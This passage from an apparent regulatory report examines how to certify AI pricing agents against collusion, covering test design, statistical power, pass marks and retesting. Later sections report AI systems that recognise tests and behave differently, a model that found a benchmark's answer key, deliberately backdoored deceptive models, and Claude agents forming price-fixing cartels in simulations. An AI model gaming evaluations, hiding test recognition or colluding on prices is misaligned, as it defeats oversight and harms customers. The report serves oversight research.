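Lee also cites an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which pairs of sellers chose quantities instead of prices. Pairs using models from different providers colluded about as much as pairs using the same model. Keppo and colleagues found larger effects from differences in patience and data, so an examiner who wants varied rivals should vary their instructions and information as well as the model provider.

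The models that kept prices high did not earn the extra profit in the mixed markets. When two models shared a market, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and all three more than GPT. In the market with Gemini and DeepSeek, the Gemini sellers charged $1.85 on average and the DeepSeek sellers $1.79, and the 6-cent difference moved many customers to DeepSeek. Once a market had settled, Gemini cut its own price in response to a new undercut only 22 per cent of the time. Lee reports the same ranking for the market with one seller of each model, except that Claude earned slightly more than DeepSeek.

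### Which agent should fail

Lee warns, based on these results, that legal authorities will find different firms depending on whether they look for the one that raised the price or the one that gained most. The first gained little, and the second may never have raised its price. Certification faces the same problem, which can be seen with two very simple agents in the standard two-seller market. One, the leader, is the agent discussed earlier that always charges the monopoly price. The other, the undercutter, always sets the price that would earn it the most immediate profit against its rival's last price.

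| Pairing | Prices | Profit per period | Each agent's profit gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two leaders | $1.925 and $1.925 | $33.75 and $33.75 | 1 and 1 |
| Leader and undercutter | $1.925 and $1.66 | $20 and $41 | −0.20 and 1.65 |
| Two undercutters | $1.473 and $1.473 | $22.30 and $22.30 | 0 and 0 |

When the leader competes against the undercutter, a rule based on each agent's own profit passes the leader and fails the undercutter, when it should do the opposite. A rule based on their average profit, 0.72, fails both. The undercutter charges 19 cents more than the competitive price, but only because its rival charges so much. If a second undercutter replaced the leader, both prices would fall to $1.473.

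A better test is to compare each agent's price with its most profitable reply to the rival's price, which is easy to calculate from a known demand formula. The undercutter's price matches that reply. The leader's best reply to $1.66 would be about $1.56, so the leader charges 37 cents too much and should fail.

Real followers may not deserve to pass so easily. At the average prices in Lee's market with Gemini and DeepSeek, a DeepSeek seller could have cut its price from $1.79 to about $1.51 and earned about 30 per cent more in that period. The DeepSeek sellers were therefore about 28 cents above their best reply, and the Gemini sellers were about 35 cents above theirs. Both models should fail, although one led and the other undercut, because a seller that trims only a few cents off a very high price helps to keep it high.

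This comparison needs some tolerance, because an agent that doesn't know the demand formula has to try different prices to learn what sells. It also needs to cover enough periods. Bichler and colleagues describe markets where one agent, the leader, set a high price and its rival learned to price just below it. The leader sometimes cut its price briefly to win customers, then raised it again. An examiner who looked at only a few periods might confuse the leader with the undercutter.

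Another way to assign responsibility is to change one agent at a time and see whether the market price moves. Riemer and colleagues did a version of this by applying their steering vector to only some of the sellers. The table shows how the market's average price and profit gain correlated with the strength of the steering, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

| Sellers steered | Correlation with price | Correlation with profit gain |
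|---|---|---|
| 1 of 2 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| 2 of 2 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| 1 of 3 | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| 2 of 3 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| 3 of 3 | 0.92 | 0.91 |

Steering one of three sellers had no statistically significant effect, though seven steering strengths are again too few to rule out a moderate effect. Correlations also don't measure how much the price moved. But the result suggests that making one firm's agent competitive may do little for customers if the other firms' agents don't change.

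Lee's data also suggest that one agent may have little effect on the average price in a market, although he concludes that a single participant can set the level of prices. In the markets where Gemini seemed to keep prices up, it ran two of the four sellers. When each model ran one seller, prices averaged only $1.41. An examiner who tests one agent among several rivals should therefore look at that agent's own prices rather than the market average.

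### Finding rivals when firms keep their agents secret

Ideally, an examiner would test an agent against the agents it will meet in the market, but firms have good reason to keep their prompts and data from competitors. The examiner can avoid this problem by writing simple policies to serve as rivals, and everyone can agree on what those policies do. They may be poor stand-ins for language models, though, since no simple policy in the examples above opens at $3.00, adjusts for 30 periods and then stops.

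Commercial models with ordinary prompts are a better approximation, and an examiner can buy access to them, as Lee did, but they become outdated quickly. Lee expects his ranking of models not to last, and he could not rule out that a provider had changed its model between his two days of testing. The examiner would also have to guess the rivals' instructions, which can matter more than the model. Keppo's two patient agents and two short-sighted agents used the same DeepSeek model, but their prices differed by 33 cents.

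The most realistic source of rivals would be the agents that firms submit for certification. An examiner could keep these agents and their prompts, and confidentially test later applicants against them. Early applicants would face few rivals, so the examiner would have to retest them as the collection grew. Detailed results could reveal a competitor's strategy, since a firm that saw how a hidden rival responded to each price cut would learn when undercutting it is profitable. The examiner could reduce this risk by giving firms only summary results from several rivals.

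Even a small collection of rival agents produces many possible markets. With ten to choose from and three of them competing against the applicant, there are 220 combinations if several sellers may use the same agent. Lee's experiment covered 11 combinations and took 176,000 calls to the models. An examiner could start with pairs, where responsibility is easiest to assign, and then build larger markets around the rivals that produced the highest prices.

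### When competitors use the same model

Riemer and colleagues ask whether firms still decide independently when they delegate pricing to the same agent, or to similar agents trained on similar data. If a few models come to dominate the market, self-play becomes a realistic test rather than an artificial one.

A firm's certificate could become misleading if its competitors switch models, even if its own agent doesn't change. In Lee's experiment, the average price was $1.41 when the four sellers each used a different model, and $1.91 when they all used Claude. The mixed market would have become the all-Claude market if the three firms using other models had switched. Certifiers would therefore need to know how many competitors use a model, as well as how it behaved against the rivals that were common when they tested it.

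Keppo and colleagues suggest that authorities encourage firms to use different kinds of algorithm. They also suggest that merger reviews consider whether a deal would align firms' pricing objectives, such as how much weight they put on future profit. They cite the German petrol study in support of variety, but that study shows the effect of every station using pricing software, not of every station using the same software.

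Lee's results are a reason not to rely on variety alone. Replacing two of four Claude sellers with DeepSeek lowered the average price from $1.91 to $1.56, while replacing them with Gemini raised it to $2.08. A regulator that required firms to use different models without testing the combinations could leave customers paying more.

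## How many runs, and where to set the pass mark

A language model's answers vary at random, so the same agent can charge different prices in two runs of the same market against the same rivals. An examiner who watches only a few runs may fail an agent that normally competes or pass one that normally overcharges. The rule for passing or failing an agent has to limit how often each mistake happens, and those limits determine how many runs the test needs.

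### Two errors and the burden of proof

A false failure mainly delays the firm and requires another test, whereas a false pass hurts customers, and the firm has no reason to report the mistake. In the standard two-seller market, customers pay 31 per cent more at the monopoly price than at the competitive price.

More runs make both false passes and false failures rarer. With a fixed number of runs, a stricter pass mark reduces false passes but increases false failures.

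Suppose a regulator will accept a profit gain of up to 0.10, on the scale from 0 for competition to 1 for monopoly. Two sellers reach that level if both charge about $1.50, roughly 3 cents above the competitive price. If the regulator bears the burden of proof, the agent passes unless there is strong evidence that it exceeds the limit. If the firm bears the burden, the agent fails unless there is strong evidence that it is within the limit.

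The verdict can depend on whether the regulator or the firm has the burden of proof. GPT-5.4 agents told only to maximise profit had an average profit gain of 0.202, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.36. The pass mark of 0.10 lies inside that interval, so the results don't show whether the true average is above or below it. The agent would therefore pass if the regulator had to prove that the average was above the mark, but fail if the firm had to prove that it was below.

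*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* puts the burden of proof on firms. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), which covers testing AI systems in general, likewise requires the test to show that the failure rate does not exceed the limit.

This gives firms a reason to pay for enough runs. If the regulator had to prove collusion, a firm could benefit from a short test of an erratic agent. For example, the DeepSeek agents whose prompt defined a cartel had an interval from −0.34 to 0.36, so 20 runs were too few to tell from profits whether they colluded. But small firms may struggle to afford a long test.

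### How many runs an average needs

The number of runs depends on how much the results vary, which published confidence intervals reveal. DeepSeek agents told to maximise profit had a profit gain of 0.442, plus or minus 0.136, over 20 runs. With 20 runs, a 95 per cent interval extends 2.093 standard errors either side of the average, so the standard deviation between runs is

0.136 × √20 ÷ 2.093 = 0.29

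Now suppose that another agent varies just as much but has a true profit gain of 0.05, half the limit. The regulator wants an agent at the limit to have only a 5 per cent chance of passing, and the firm wants its own agent to have an 80 per cent chance. The test then needs

runs = [(1.645 + 0.842) × 0.29 ÷ (0.10 − 0.05)]² ≈ 208

The 1.645 comes from the 5 per cent error rate and the 0.842 from the 80 per cent chance of passing, which statisticians call the test's power. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends using power analysis to check whether an evaluation can test a given hypothesis.

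With 208 runs, the agent passes if its average profit gain is below about 0.067. With only 20 runs, the average would have to be below −0.01, so even a perfectly competitive agent would fail more than half the time.

The table repeats the calculation for agents that vary less or more, assuming that every published interval comes from 20 runs.

| Agent that supplies the variation | Standard deviation | Runs if the true profit gain is 0 | Runs if it is 0.05 |
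|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, told to avoid collusion | 0.088 | 5 | 19 |
| DeepSeek, told to maximise profit | 0.290 | 52 | 208 |
| DeepSeek, told to avoid collusion | 0.605 | 226 | 905 |

A consistent agent therefore takes far fewer runs to certify. The figure of five runs for GPT-5.4 should be about seven, because so few runs give a poor estimate of the variation. A certifier should also set a minimum sample size, as does the software package described in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which offers no guarantees below its minimum.

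The examiner must also count runs, not individual prices. Twenty runs of 300 periods with two sellers produce 12,000 prices, but each price depends on earlier ones, so there are only 20 independent results. Treating the prices as independent would make the confidence interval too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40 to 60 per cent too small. A pricing test that understated its standard errors by that much would need about three to six times as many runs to reach its reported precision.

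### A band around the competitive price

Riemer and colleagues require prices near the competitive level as well as low profits, but a rule that demanded exactly that level would be too strict. When steered towards competition, their DeepSeek agents charged $1.494 on average, plus or minus 1.3 cents. This is statistically different from the competitive price of $1.473, although the 2-cent gap hardly matters to customers. More runs would make the difference more certain, so under such a rule a firm that tested its agent more thoroughly would be more likely to fail.

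Equivalence testing avoids this problem. The examiner chooses a band of acceptable prices, and the agent passes if the whole confidence interval falls inside it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* uses this method with bounds fixed in advance. That precaution matters here too, because an examiner who had seen the results could choose a band to fit those results.

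Here is how five agents from the experiments by Riemer and colleagues would do with a band of 5 cents either side of $1.473 and a profit-gain limit of 0.10. The last is Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, which the researchers also steered towards competition.

| Agent | Price interval | Inside the band? | Profit gain interval | Below 0.10? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, told to maximise profit | $1.599 to $1.739 | No | 0.306 to 0.578 | No |
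| DeepSeek, steered | $1.481 to $1.507 | Yes | −0.029 to 0.055 | Yes |
| GPT-5.4, told to maximise profit | $1.486 to $1.622 | Unclear | 0.042 to 0.362 | Unclear |
| GPT-5.4, told to avoid collusion | $1.459 to $1.489 | Yes | −0.041 to 0.041 | Yes |
| Qwen3-14B, steered | $1.524 to $1.614 | No | −0.054 to 0.052 | Yes |

Only the steered DeepSeek agent and the GPT-5.4 agent told to avoid collusion pass both parts. The Qwen agent would pass if only profits counted, even though it charged almost 10 cents too much. If the firm bears the burden of proof, "unclear" counts as a failure.

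The width of the band is a policy choice. Two sellers who both charged 5 cents above the competitive price would have a profit gain of about 0.18, so for steady agents the profit limit is stricter than the band. When a rival overcharges, the examiner should centre the band on the agent's most profitable reply instead of on $1.473.

### Agents that collude only occasionally

An agent can meet both limits on average and still collude in some runs. Suppose it charges the competitive price in 95 per cent of runs and colludes perfectly in the rest. Its average profit gain is 0.05 and its average price is about $1.50, so both averages are within the limits. But customers in the markets where it colludes would pay the full monopoly price.

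To catch such an agent, the examiner can count collusive runs, for instance those where the price ends more than halfway to the monopoly level. If the true rate of such runs is r, the chance of seeing none in n runs is (1 − r)ⁿ. The highest rate that still leaves a 5 per cent chance of a clean record is

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Runs, none of them collusive | Highest plausible rate of collusion |
|---|---|
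| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 6% |
| 300 | 1% |

Five runs might be almost enough to show that GPT-5.4's average is low, but they could easily miss an agent that colludes a third of the time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 10 to 50 runs as typical for testing an agent on a fixed task, and requires success on every run if safety is critical. By this calculation, an agent that passes all 50 runs could still have a failure rate of nearly 6 per cent.

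Requiring a perfect record also fails some good agents. To show that its collusion rate is below 5 per cent, an agent must complete 59 runs without colluding, and an agent that colludes in 1 per cent of runs would do so only 55 per cent of the time. If the examiner allows one collusive run, the test needs 93 runs, but the same agent passes 76 per cent of the time. *CORE-RL* (2026) recommends the Clopper–Pearson interval, an exact method, for such calculations because common approximations are unreliable when failures are very rare. The method assumes that runs are independent.

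A low rate of collusion can still matter once many firms use the agent. If it colludes in 1 per cent of markets, it has a 63 per cent chance of colluding in at least one of 100 separate markets.

Long deployments cause a related problem. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) analyses it for agents that might complete a dangerous task in several steps. In the paper's example, an agent has failed all ten tests of each of four steps. If every later failure sends the agent back to the start, these results are enough to conclude, with 97.5 per cent confidence, that it has at most a 1 per cent chance of finishing the task within 169 attempts at individual steps. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the same limit holds for only 10 attempts.

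Prices might build up in a similar way. If sellers raise prices a little at a time and each increase lasts, a clean record over 300 periods is weaker evidence about the next 3,000 than it would be if price wars kept returning the market to the competitive level. A certifier could check for this by making some runs much longer than the rest.

### One overall score or a pass in every market

A certifier who tests an agent in 20 markets could average the results or require a pass in each. The average takes fewer runs to estimate, but an agent can pass on average while colluding in one market. An agent that competes perfectly in 19 markets and colludes perfectly in the other has an average profit gain of 0.05, well within the limit.

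Requiring a pass everywhere would expose that agent, but it also gives a good agent 20 chances to fail by bad luck. If each market has a 5 per cent false-failure rate and the results are independent, the chance of at least one false failure is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

To bring this down to about 5 per cent, the certifier can divide the permitted error by the number of markets, a method known as the Bonferroni correction. Each market then has a false-failure rate of 0.25 per cent.

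If the regulator bears the burden of proof, it can reach that rate by demanding stronger evidence before failing an agent, although more collusive agents will then pass. If the firm bears the burden, the standard of evidence in each market can stay the same, because an agent that exceeds the limit in any market has at most a 5 per cent chance of passing there, and so of passing overall. The firm instead needs more runs to reduce false failures. For the agent with a standard deviation of 0.29 and a true profit gain of 0.05, the number of runs rises from about 364 to 665 in each market, or 13,300 in total.

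A compromise would be to limit the average to 0.10 and each market to 0.30, the level reached when both sellers charge about $1.56. The same agent would then need only about 27 runs per market, or 540 in total, which would easily be enough to check the average too. But the agent could charge up to 9 cents too much in some markets and still pass. Occasional collusion in a single market would also be hard to spot, since an agent that colludes in about 10 per cent of runs there could still produce 27 clean ones.

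The 20 markets are themselves a sample of those the agent might enter. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which NIST, the US standards agency, released in February 2026, distinguishes performance on a test's questions from performance on the larger population of similar questions. The estimate for the larger population needs a wider interval because a different selection of questions might have given another result.

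For pricing agents, this is a reason to add markets before adding runs. Suppose an agent's true profit gain varies between markets with a standard deviation of 0.20, and its results vary between runs in the same market with a standard deviation of 0.29. Ten runs in each of 20 markets then estimate the average gain across all such markets with a standard error of 0.049. Increasing this to 100 runs per market reduces the error only to 0.045, but spreading the original 200 runs over 200 markets reduces it to 0.025. One run is too few to judge the agent in any particular market, so a certifier might test it briefly in many markets and in depth in a few.

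### The cost of runs and repeated attempts

In self-play, each run of 300 periods takes 600 calls to the model. If each reasoning trace has 3,000 tokens and the developer charges $10 per million tokens, 208 runs would cost about $3,700. The compromise test would cost about $9,700, and the strict one, with 13,300 runs, about $240,000. A large retailer could afford any of these, but the strict test might keep small sellers out.

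Official guidance does not say how much testing is enough. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises evaluators to balance statistical power against their budget. It does not cover tests of how AI agents perform or how models tend to behave, both of which a pricing certificate would need. According to ExecutiveGov, NIST's draft guidance on automated benchmarks recommends confidence intervals or standard errors and warns against generalising beyond a benchmark's intended scope.

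Certifiers could save money by stopping early when the result is obvious, but they have to plan this in advance. If a firm can check the results after every run and stop as soon as its agent passes, the false-pass rate rises above 5 per cent. Unlimited retesting has the same effect. A firm that keeps resubmitting an agent exactly at the limit has a 51 per cent chance of at least one pass in 14 attempts. Certifiers could prevent this by pooling the results of all attempts with the same agent, and by requiring a firm that claims to have fixed its agent to show what it changed.

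## Agents that behave differently when tested

A test with enough runs can measure precisely how an agent sets prices during the test, but the agent may set prices differently for customers later. This can happen for three reasons. The developer may have trained the agent on the test's scenarios, or deliberately built it to behave differently under test conditions. The model may also recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and act differently even though nobody designed it to.

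Adding test runs does not correct for an agent that behaves differently when tested. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Evaluation Differential* that an average score cannot reveal how far a model's behaviour differs between test-like and ordinary conditions. In their example, a model schemes (secretly works against its instructions) in 5 per cent of test runs, below a limit of 10 per cent. If the test setting suppresses scheming by 20 percentage points, the rate in ordinary use is 25 per cent. Likewise, an agent with a profit gain of 0.05 in a certifier's simulations might reach 0.25 or 0.80 in a real market, and the certifier could not detect the difference with either 208 or 13,300 runs.

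### Training on the test

If a certifier always used the standard two-seller market, a developer could train an agent to charge the competitive price there, $1.473, and the agent might learn nothing else. This can also happen by accident, because developers train language models on text from the internet and that price appears in published research.

Riemer and colleagues therefore want certifiers to keep their scenarios off the public internet and replace them often. Training an agent to compete in thousands of varied markets serves the regulator's purpose if the agent then competes in new ones too. The examiner can check this by comparing the agent's results on old and new scenarios. An agent with a profit gain near zero in the old markets and 0.4 in similar new ones has probably memorised the answers.

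A published test can give misleading results even if no model was trained on it. Vishwarupe and colleagues describe an incident that Anthropic reported in March 2026. Its model Claude Opus 4.6 was taking BrowseComp, a test of web research, when it recognised that the questions looked like a benchmark. It identified which one, found the answer key and used it. A pricing agent with web access could similarly find a published competitive price, so examiners should at least record what an agent looks up.

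### Volkswagen's emissions software

Volkswagen is the best-known case of a company designing a product to behave differently when tested. Regulators measured car emissions in a laboratory, using a driving pattern that manufacturers knew in advance. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing software that detected this test from readings such as speed and the position of the steering wheel. The software ran the emissions controls fully during the test and reduced them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The accusation covered about 482,000 diesel cars in the United States, and Volkswagen said about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

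Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy by driving cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment. They published their results in 2014, and Volkswagen at first blamed technical problems. It admitted the deception only after regulators made clear that they would not approve its 2016 diesel models without an explanation. In 2017, the company pleaded guilty in the United States and agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty.

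A developer could do something similar with a language model. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Hubinger and colleagues in which researchers deliberately made models deceptive and the deception persisted through safety training. Further training by the firm that buys a model might therefore not remove such behaviour.

Hartline and colleagues cite Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests as a warning that the inputs which trigger collusion could be hidden from an examiner. Riemer and colleagues use the same case as a parallel for evaluation awareness. A model that prices differently because it has detected a test could harm customers as much as one designed to cheat, but the legal position would be very different. Investigators could establish that Volkswagen's employees designed the software to cheat, whereas the model's developers may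 never have decided that it should behave differently in tests.

The remedy is also harder to apply to pricing agents. The West Virginia researchers could measure the same gases on the road as in the laboratory and compare the results with a known limit. Anyone can observe an online seller's prices, but nobody knows the competitive price in a real market to compare them with.

### Telling agents that someone is watching

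Riemer and colleagues tested whether their DeepSeek agents would set different prices when told that the government was monitoring their behaviour, their thoughts or both to ensure that they were not colluding. The table gives the profit gain under each version of the prompt.

| Instruction to both agents | No mention of monitoring | Behaviour monitored | Thoughts monitored | Both monitored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
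| Maximise profit | 0.442 | 0.278 | 0.439 | 0.278 |
| Maximise profit, with a hint to cooperate | 0.323 | 0.372 | 0.621 | 0.318 |
| Maximise profit by colluding | 0.611 | 0.599 | 0.525 | 0.593 |

With the plain instruction, warning agents that their behaviour was being monitored seemed to reduce collusion by more than a third. But the 95 per cent confidence intervals, 0.31 to 0.58 without the warning and 0.10 to 0.46 with it, overlap considerably. If the warning had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in seven.

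The increase in profit gain from 0.323 to 0.621 is better supported. Their intervals do not overlap, and the difference remains statistically significant after correcting for the nine comparisons in the table. The increase is still hard to explain, because the profit gain was only 0.318 when the prompt mentioned monitoring of both thoughts and behaviour.

Garra's warning to pricing agents, mentioned earlier, was also about monitoring. Without the warning, all seven runs with the prompt that produced higher prices ended above the competitive price, on average 57 per cent of the way from there to the monopoly price. Most runs with that prompt still ended above the competitive price when the agents were warned.

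These experiments give only indirect evidence about certification. An agent warned that the government is looking for collusion can also infer that collusion is unwelcome, so any fall in prices may be a response to that implied instruction. An agent in a certification test would receive no such warning and would have to recognise the test from the scenario.

### How often models recognise a test

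In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models could distinguish tests from real use. They collected 746 records of chats and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They then asked each model up to five questions about each record, for example whether its main purpose was to get a useful result or to assess the model. A record's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

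The researchers summarised the results with AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test record as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect recognition would give 1. Scores ranged from 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) to 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6). In each of the three commercial families, the newest model scored highest.

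Li and colleagues treat these figures as an upper limit, because a model may not consider whether it is being tested unless someone asks. Other researchers have looked for unprompted recognition, either in what a model writes or in its activations. The table includes figures from other work, as reported by Li's and Vishwarupe's teams, and one figure from *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of unofficial notes on Anthropic's report about Claude Mythos Preview.

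| Model | What researchers examined | Signs of recognition | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Reasoning in tests for scheming | Up to a third of runs | Li and colleagues |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Written remarks, early and late in training | Rose from 20% to 80% | Li and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Written remarks in one alignment test | About 9% of transcripts | Vishwarupe and colleagues |
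| Claude Mythos Preview | Activations in the main behavioural tests | About 29% of transcripts | *Evaluation Awareness* |

The rates are not comparable because the tests and methods differ. A separate Anthropic study, which Vishwarupe and colleagues also describe, found activations consistent with recognising a test in about 26 per cent of problems from a coding benchmark and 16 per cent of cases in a test of destructive behaviour, compared with below 1 per cent of real conversations that users had agreed to share.

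Anthropic's later reports give no sign that the problem is going away. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was significantly more likely than earlier models to mention that it was being tested. It also reported that Claude Mythos 5 recognised tests at significant rates and did not always say so.

A strongly collusive agent that recognised tests at rates like those for Mythos Preview would still fail a pricing test. Suppose an agent competes perfectly when it recognises a test and otherwise has a profit gain of 0.442. If it recognised 29 per cent of runs as tests, its average would be 0.71 × 0.442 = 0.31, well above the limit of 0.10 used earlier. It would have to recognise more than 77 per cent of runs to get below the limit. But pricing scenarios from the same certifier may be very similar, so a model that recognises one might recognise nearly all of them.

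### Whether recognition changes behaviour

A model that recognises a test may still act as it would anywhere else. The strongest evidence that recognition affects behaviour comes from experiments that add or remove it. Vishwarupe and colleagues report that OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, found more covert behaviour when they suppressed a model's reasoning about its situation, and less when they inserted reasoning about being tested. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites a similar result from Anthropic, whose researchers steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from mentioning tests and found that it became more likely in some cases to misbehave in scenarios designed to tempt it.

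Other results suggest a smaller or less predictable effect. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* summarises work by Abdelnabi and Salem, who found that steering this awareness had effects that differed in size and direction between models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that Knecht and colleagues found little change in behaviour when reasoning models said they were in a test. Anthropic reported "only modest behavioral effects" for Claude Opus 4.8. Even so, *A Calibrated Instrument* mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of a model because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

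None of these figures comes from a pricing test. The closest evidence is from Vending-Bench, in which the company Andon Labs has models run simulated vending machine businesses. Its report *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* describes two opposite effects of recognising the simulation. Sometimes Claude Opus 4.8 used the simulation as an excuse to behave badly, since no real person would suffer. At other times it was more cautious because the simulation might penalise it, and it turned down a price-fixing deal as "risky and probably against the rules".

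An agent may behave badly even when it recognises that it is in a simulation. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports that Claude agreed with a rival to fix the price of bottled water at $3, and that the model indicated it knew it was in a simulation. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, the newer Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations.

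A pricing test could therefore fail an agent that would compete in a real market, or pass one that would collude there. The Vending-Bench evidence is too limited to show which error is more common. Its agents could make explicit deals with one another, unlike those in the standard pricing experiments, and the reports do not compare how the same agent behaves when it recognises that it is being tested and when it does not. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) also cautions that such a simulation does not prove how a model would act in a live business.

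### Looking for recognition in an agent's words

Riemer and colleagues expect that examiners will not be able to filter out runs in which an agent recognises a test by reading its output and reasoning and discarding any run that mentions one. Their steering experiment changed prices without making the judges more suspicious of the reasoning, and they argue that recognising a test could also change an agent's prices without appearing in the text.

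Evidence from unaltered models supports this conclusion better than the steering experiment does. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's finding that the model mentioned tests less often than its predecessor but could often tell tests from real use without saying so. Li and colleagues report that models which do not write out their reasoning mention tests less than 1 per cent of the time.

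It can even be unclear whether newer models mention being tested more often than earlier ones. *Claude Opus 4.8: The System Card*, a commentary on Anthropic's report, notes that one measure showed Opus 4.8 mentioning tests more often than recent models, while another suggested the opposite.

A trace that does not mention a test is therefore poor evidence that the agent did not notice one. Remarks about a test are still worth recording, as the Vending-Bench examples show, because they give an examiner a reason to doubt a pass and repeat the run in a more realistic form.

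The argument also allows for some checks on outputs. An examiner can run the same market twice, once as an obvious exercise and once in the format of the firm's own pricing system, and compare the prices. This measures the effect of the test setting directly, whatever the agent writes. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose an audit based on such a comparison. They note that the wording of a task may change behaviour even if the model does not recognise that it is being tested, and the comparison would also reveal that.

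The comparison needs about 132 runs in each form to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.10 in profit gain, if results vary as much as they did for the DeepSeek agents told to maximise profit. The comparison fails if the agent recognises both forms as tests, because its prices would then match across the two.

### Making the test look like the market

Frequently replacing the test scenarios makes memorising them less useful, but does little to stop an agent from recognising that it is being tested. A scenario that no model has seen can still look artificial. Riemer and colleagues' prompt, for instance, gives a cost of exactly $1 and states that no customer would pay more than $2.89.

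Tests built from real records would look more natural to an agent. Li and colleagues describe a method that Williams and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2025. Researchers remove the last response from a real conversation and have another model write a new one. A certifier could similarly give a pricing agent a shop's real sales history up to a certain day and ask it for the next price.

When Li's team tested the method on conversations, the identity of the original model still explained between 8 and 11 per cent of the variation in scores, even when the researchers replaced the last nine messages. A price history might similarly show the habits of whoever set the earlier prices, though nobody has tested whether a pricing agent would detect them.

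A more serious difficulty for pricing is that the records show only how customers and rivals responded to the price the shop actually charged. If the agent chooses another price, the examiner has to estimate what would have happened next. The examiner also does not know the competitive price. Real records can therefore be used to test a single realistic decision, but not to reproduce a 300-period market.

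Combining the two would be more useful. The certifier could take product descriptions, data formats and seasonal patterns from real shops, and calculate the sales with a known demand formula. The certifier would then know the competitive price, and the agent's input would be roughly what it receives in real use. Pricing agents may be easier to test realistically than chatbots, because much of their ordinary input is tables of numbers from other software.

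### Reducing recognition from the inside

Riemer and colleagues suggest a more direct approach. An examiner could use probes, programs that estimate from a model's activations whether it represents the situation as a test, and then steer the activations in the opposite direction. The researchers used the same technique to change prices.

The suggestion relies on a 2025 study by Hua and colleagues, which *A Calibrated Instrument* summarises. Hua's team trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its activations during a test until it behaved as it did with real users. Li and colleagues cite other work showing that simple probes can detect signs of evaluation awareness in open models.

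Hua and colleagues had trained their model to behave differently when tested, so they could check whether steering had removed the difference. A certifier could not make this check, because it would not know how an agent behaves in a real market. If steering raised an agent's price from $1.48 to $1.70, the steering might have stopped the agent from recognising the test, or it might have made the agent worse at pricing. Applying random changes of the same strength would show how easily the agent's prices shift, but not which of the two had happened.

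Steering also requires access to the model's activations. An examiner can get this by downloading an open model, but would need the developer's help with a commercial model such as GPT-5.4. For now, steering is more useful for deciding which agents need further testing than for deciding whether an agent passes. If an agent's prices rise when the examiner suppresses its recognition of the test, the examiner has good reason to seek more evidence before accepting the original result.

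### Secrecy and a firm's right to contest a failure

Secret scenarios protect the test but make it harder for a firm to challenge a mistake. If a secret test contained a wrong competitive price, like the one Riemer and colleagues list for their $3.20 product, agents that priced perfectly could fail, and their firms would have no way to find out why.

Complete openness about the test would be worse for customers, because developers could prepare agents for the exact markets in it. Hartline and colleagues avoid this problem by auditing data from actual use under a public rule. A firm that prepares for the audit by setting good prices in its real market has done what the regulator wanted. But the audit needs data from an agent already in use, so it cannot replace a test before deployment.

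A certifier could publish its methods and keep only the particular scenarios secret. Firms would know the kinds of demand formula, the range of costs, the pass mark and how the certifier calculates competitive prices, but not which costs, products and rivals their agents would face. Anyone could then check the method for errors before any agent failed.

After an agent fails, the firm should receive the full record of the scenarios it failed, including the demand formula and every price. The certifier would then have to stop using those scenarios, which takes little work if it can generate new ones automatically. Each disclosure also shows developers what the test looks like, so the certifier should change how new scenarios are presented as well as their numbers.

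Even then, the certifier would have to keep some information confidential, such as the pricing strategies of other firms' agents that it used as rivals. An independent expert could rerun the disputed scenarios and check the calculations without revealing those strategies to the firm. The firm would have to trust the expert on this evidence, but it could still check the demand formula, the competitive price and its own agent's decisions.

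## What a certificate covers and what cancels it

A retailer will probably want to keep changing its pricing agent after the agent passes the test. It may add products, reword an instruction or move to its supplier's newest model, and any of these could change the agent's prices. The certificate therefore has to state exactly what the examiner tested and which changes cancel it.

### The model and everything around it

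The same model can pass or fail depending on its instructions, so a certificate for the model alone would have to cover both agents that pass and agents that fail. In Garra's largest experiment, pairs of DeepSeek-V3.1 agents competed 21 times with each of the two prompts from the study by Fish and colleagues. Prices ended above the competitive level in 76 per cent of runs with the prompt that stressed profit, but in 29 per cent with the prompt that mentioned undercutting.

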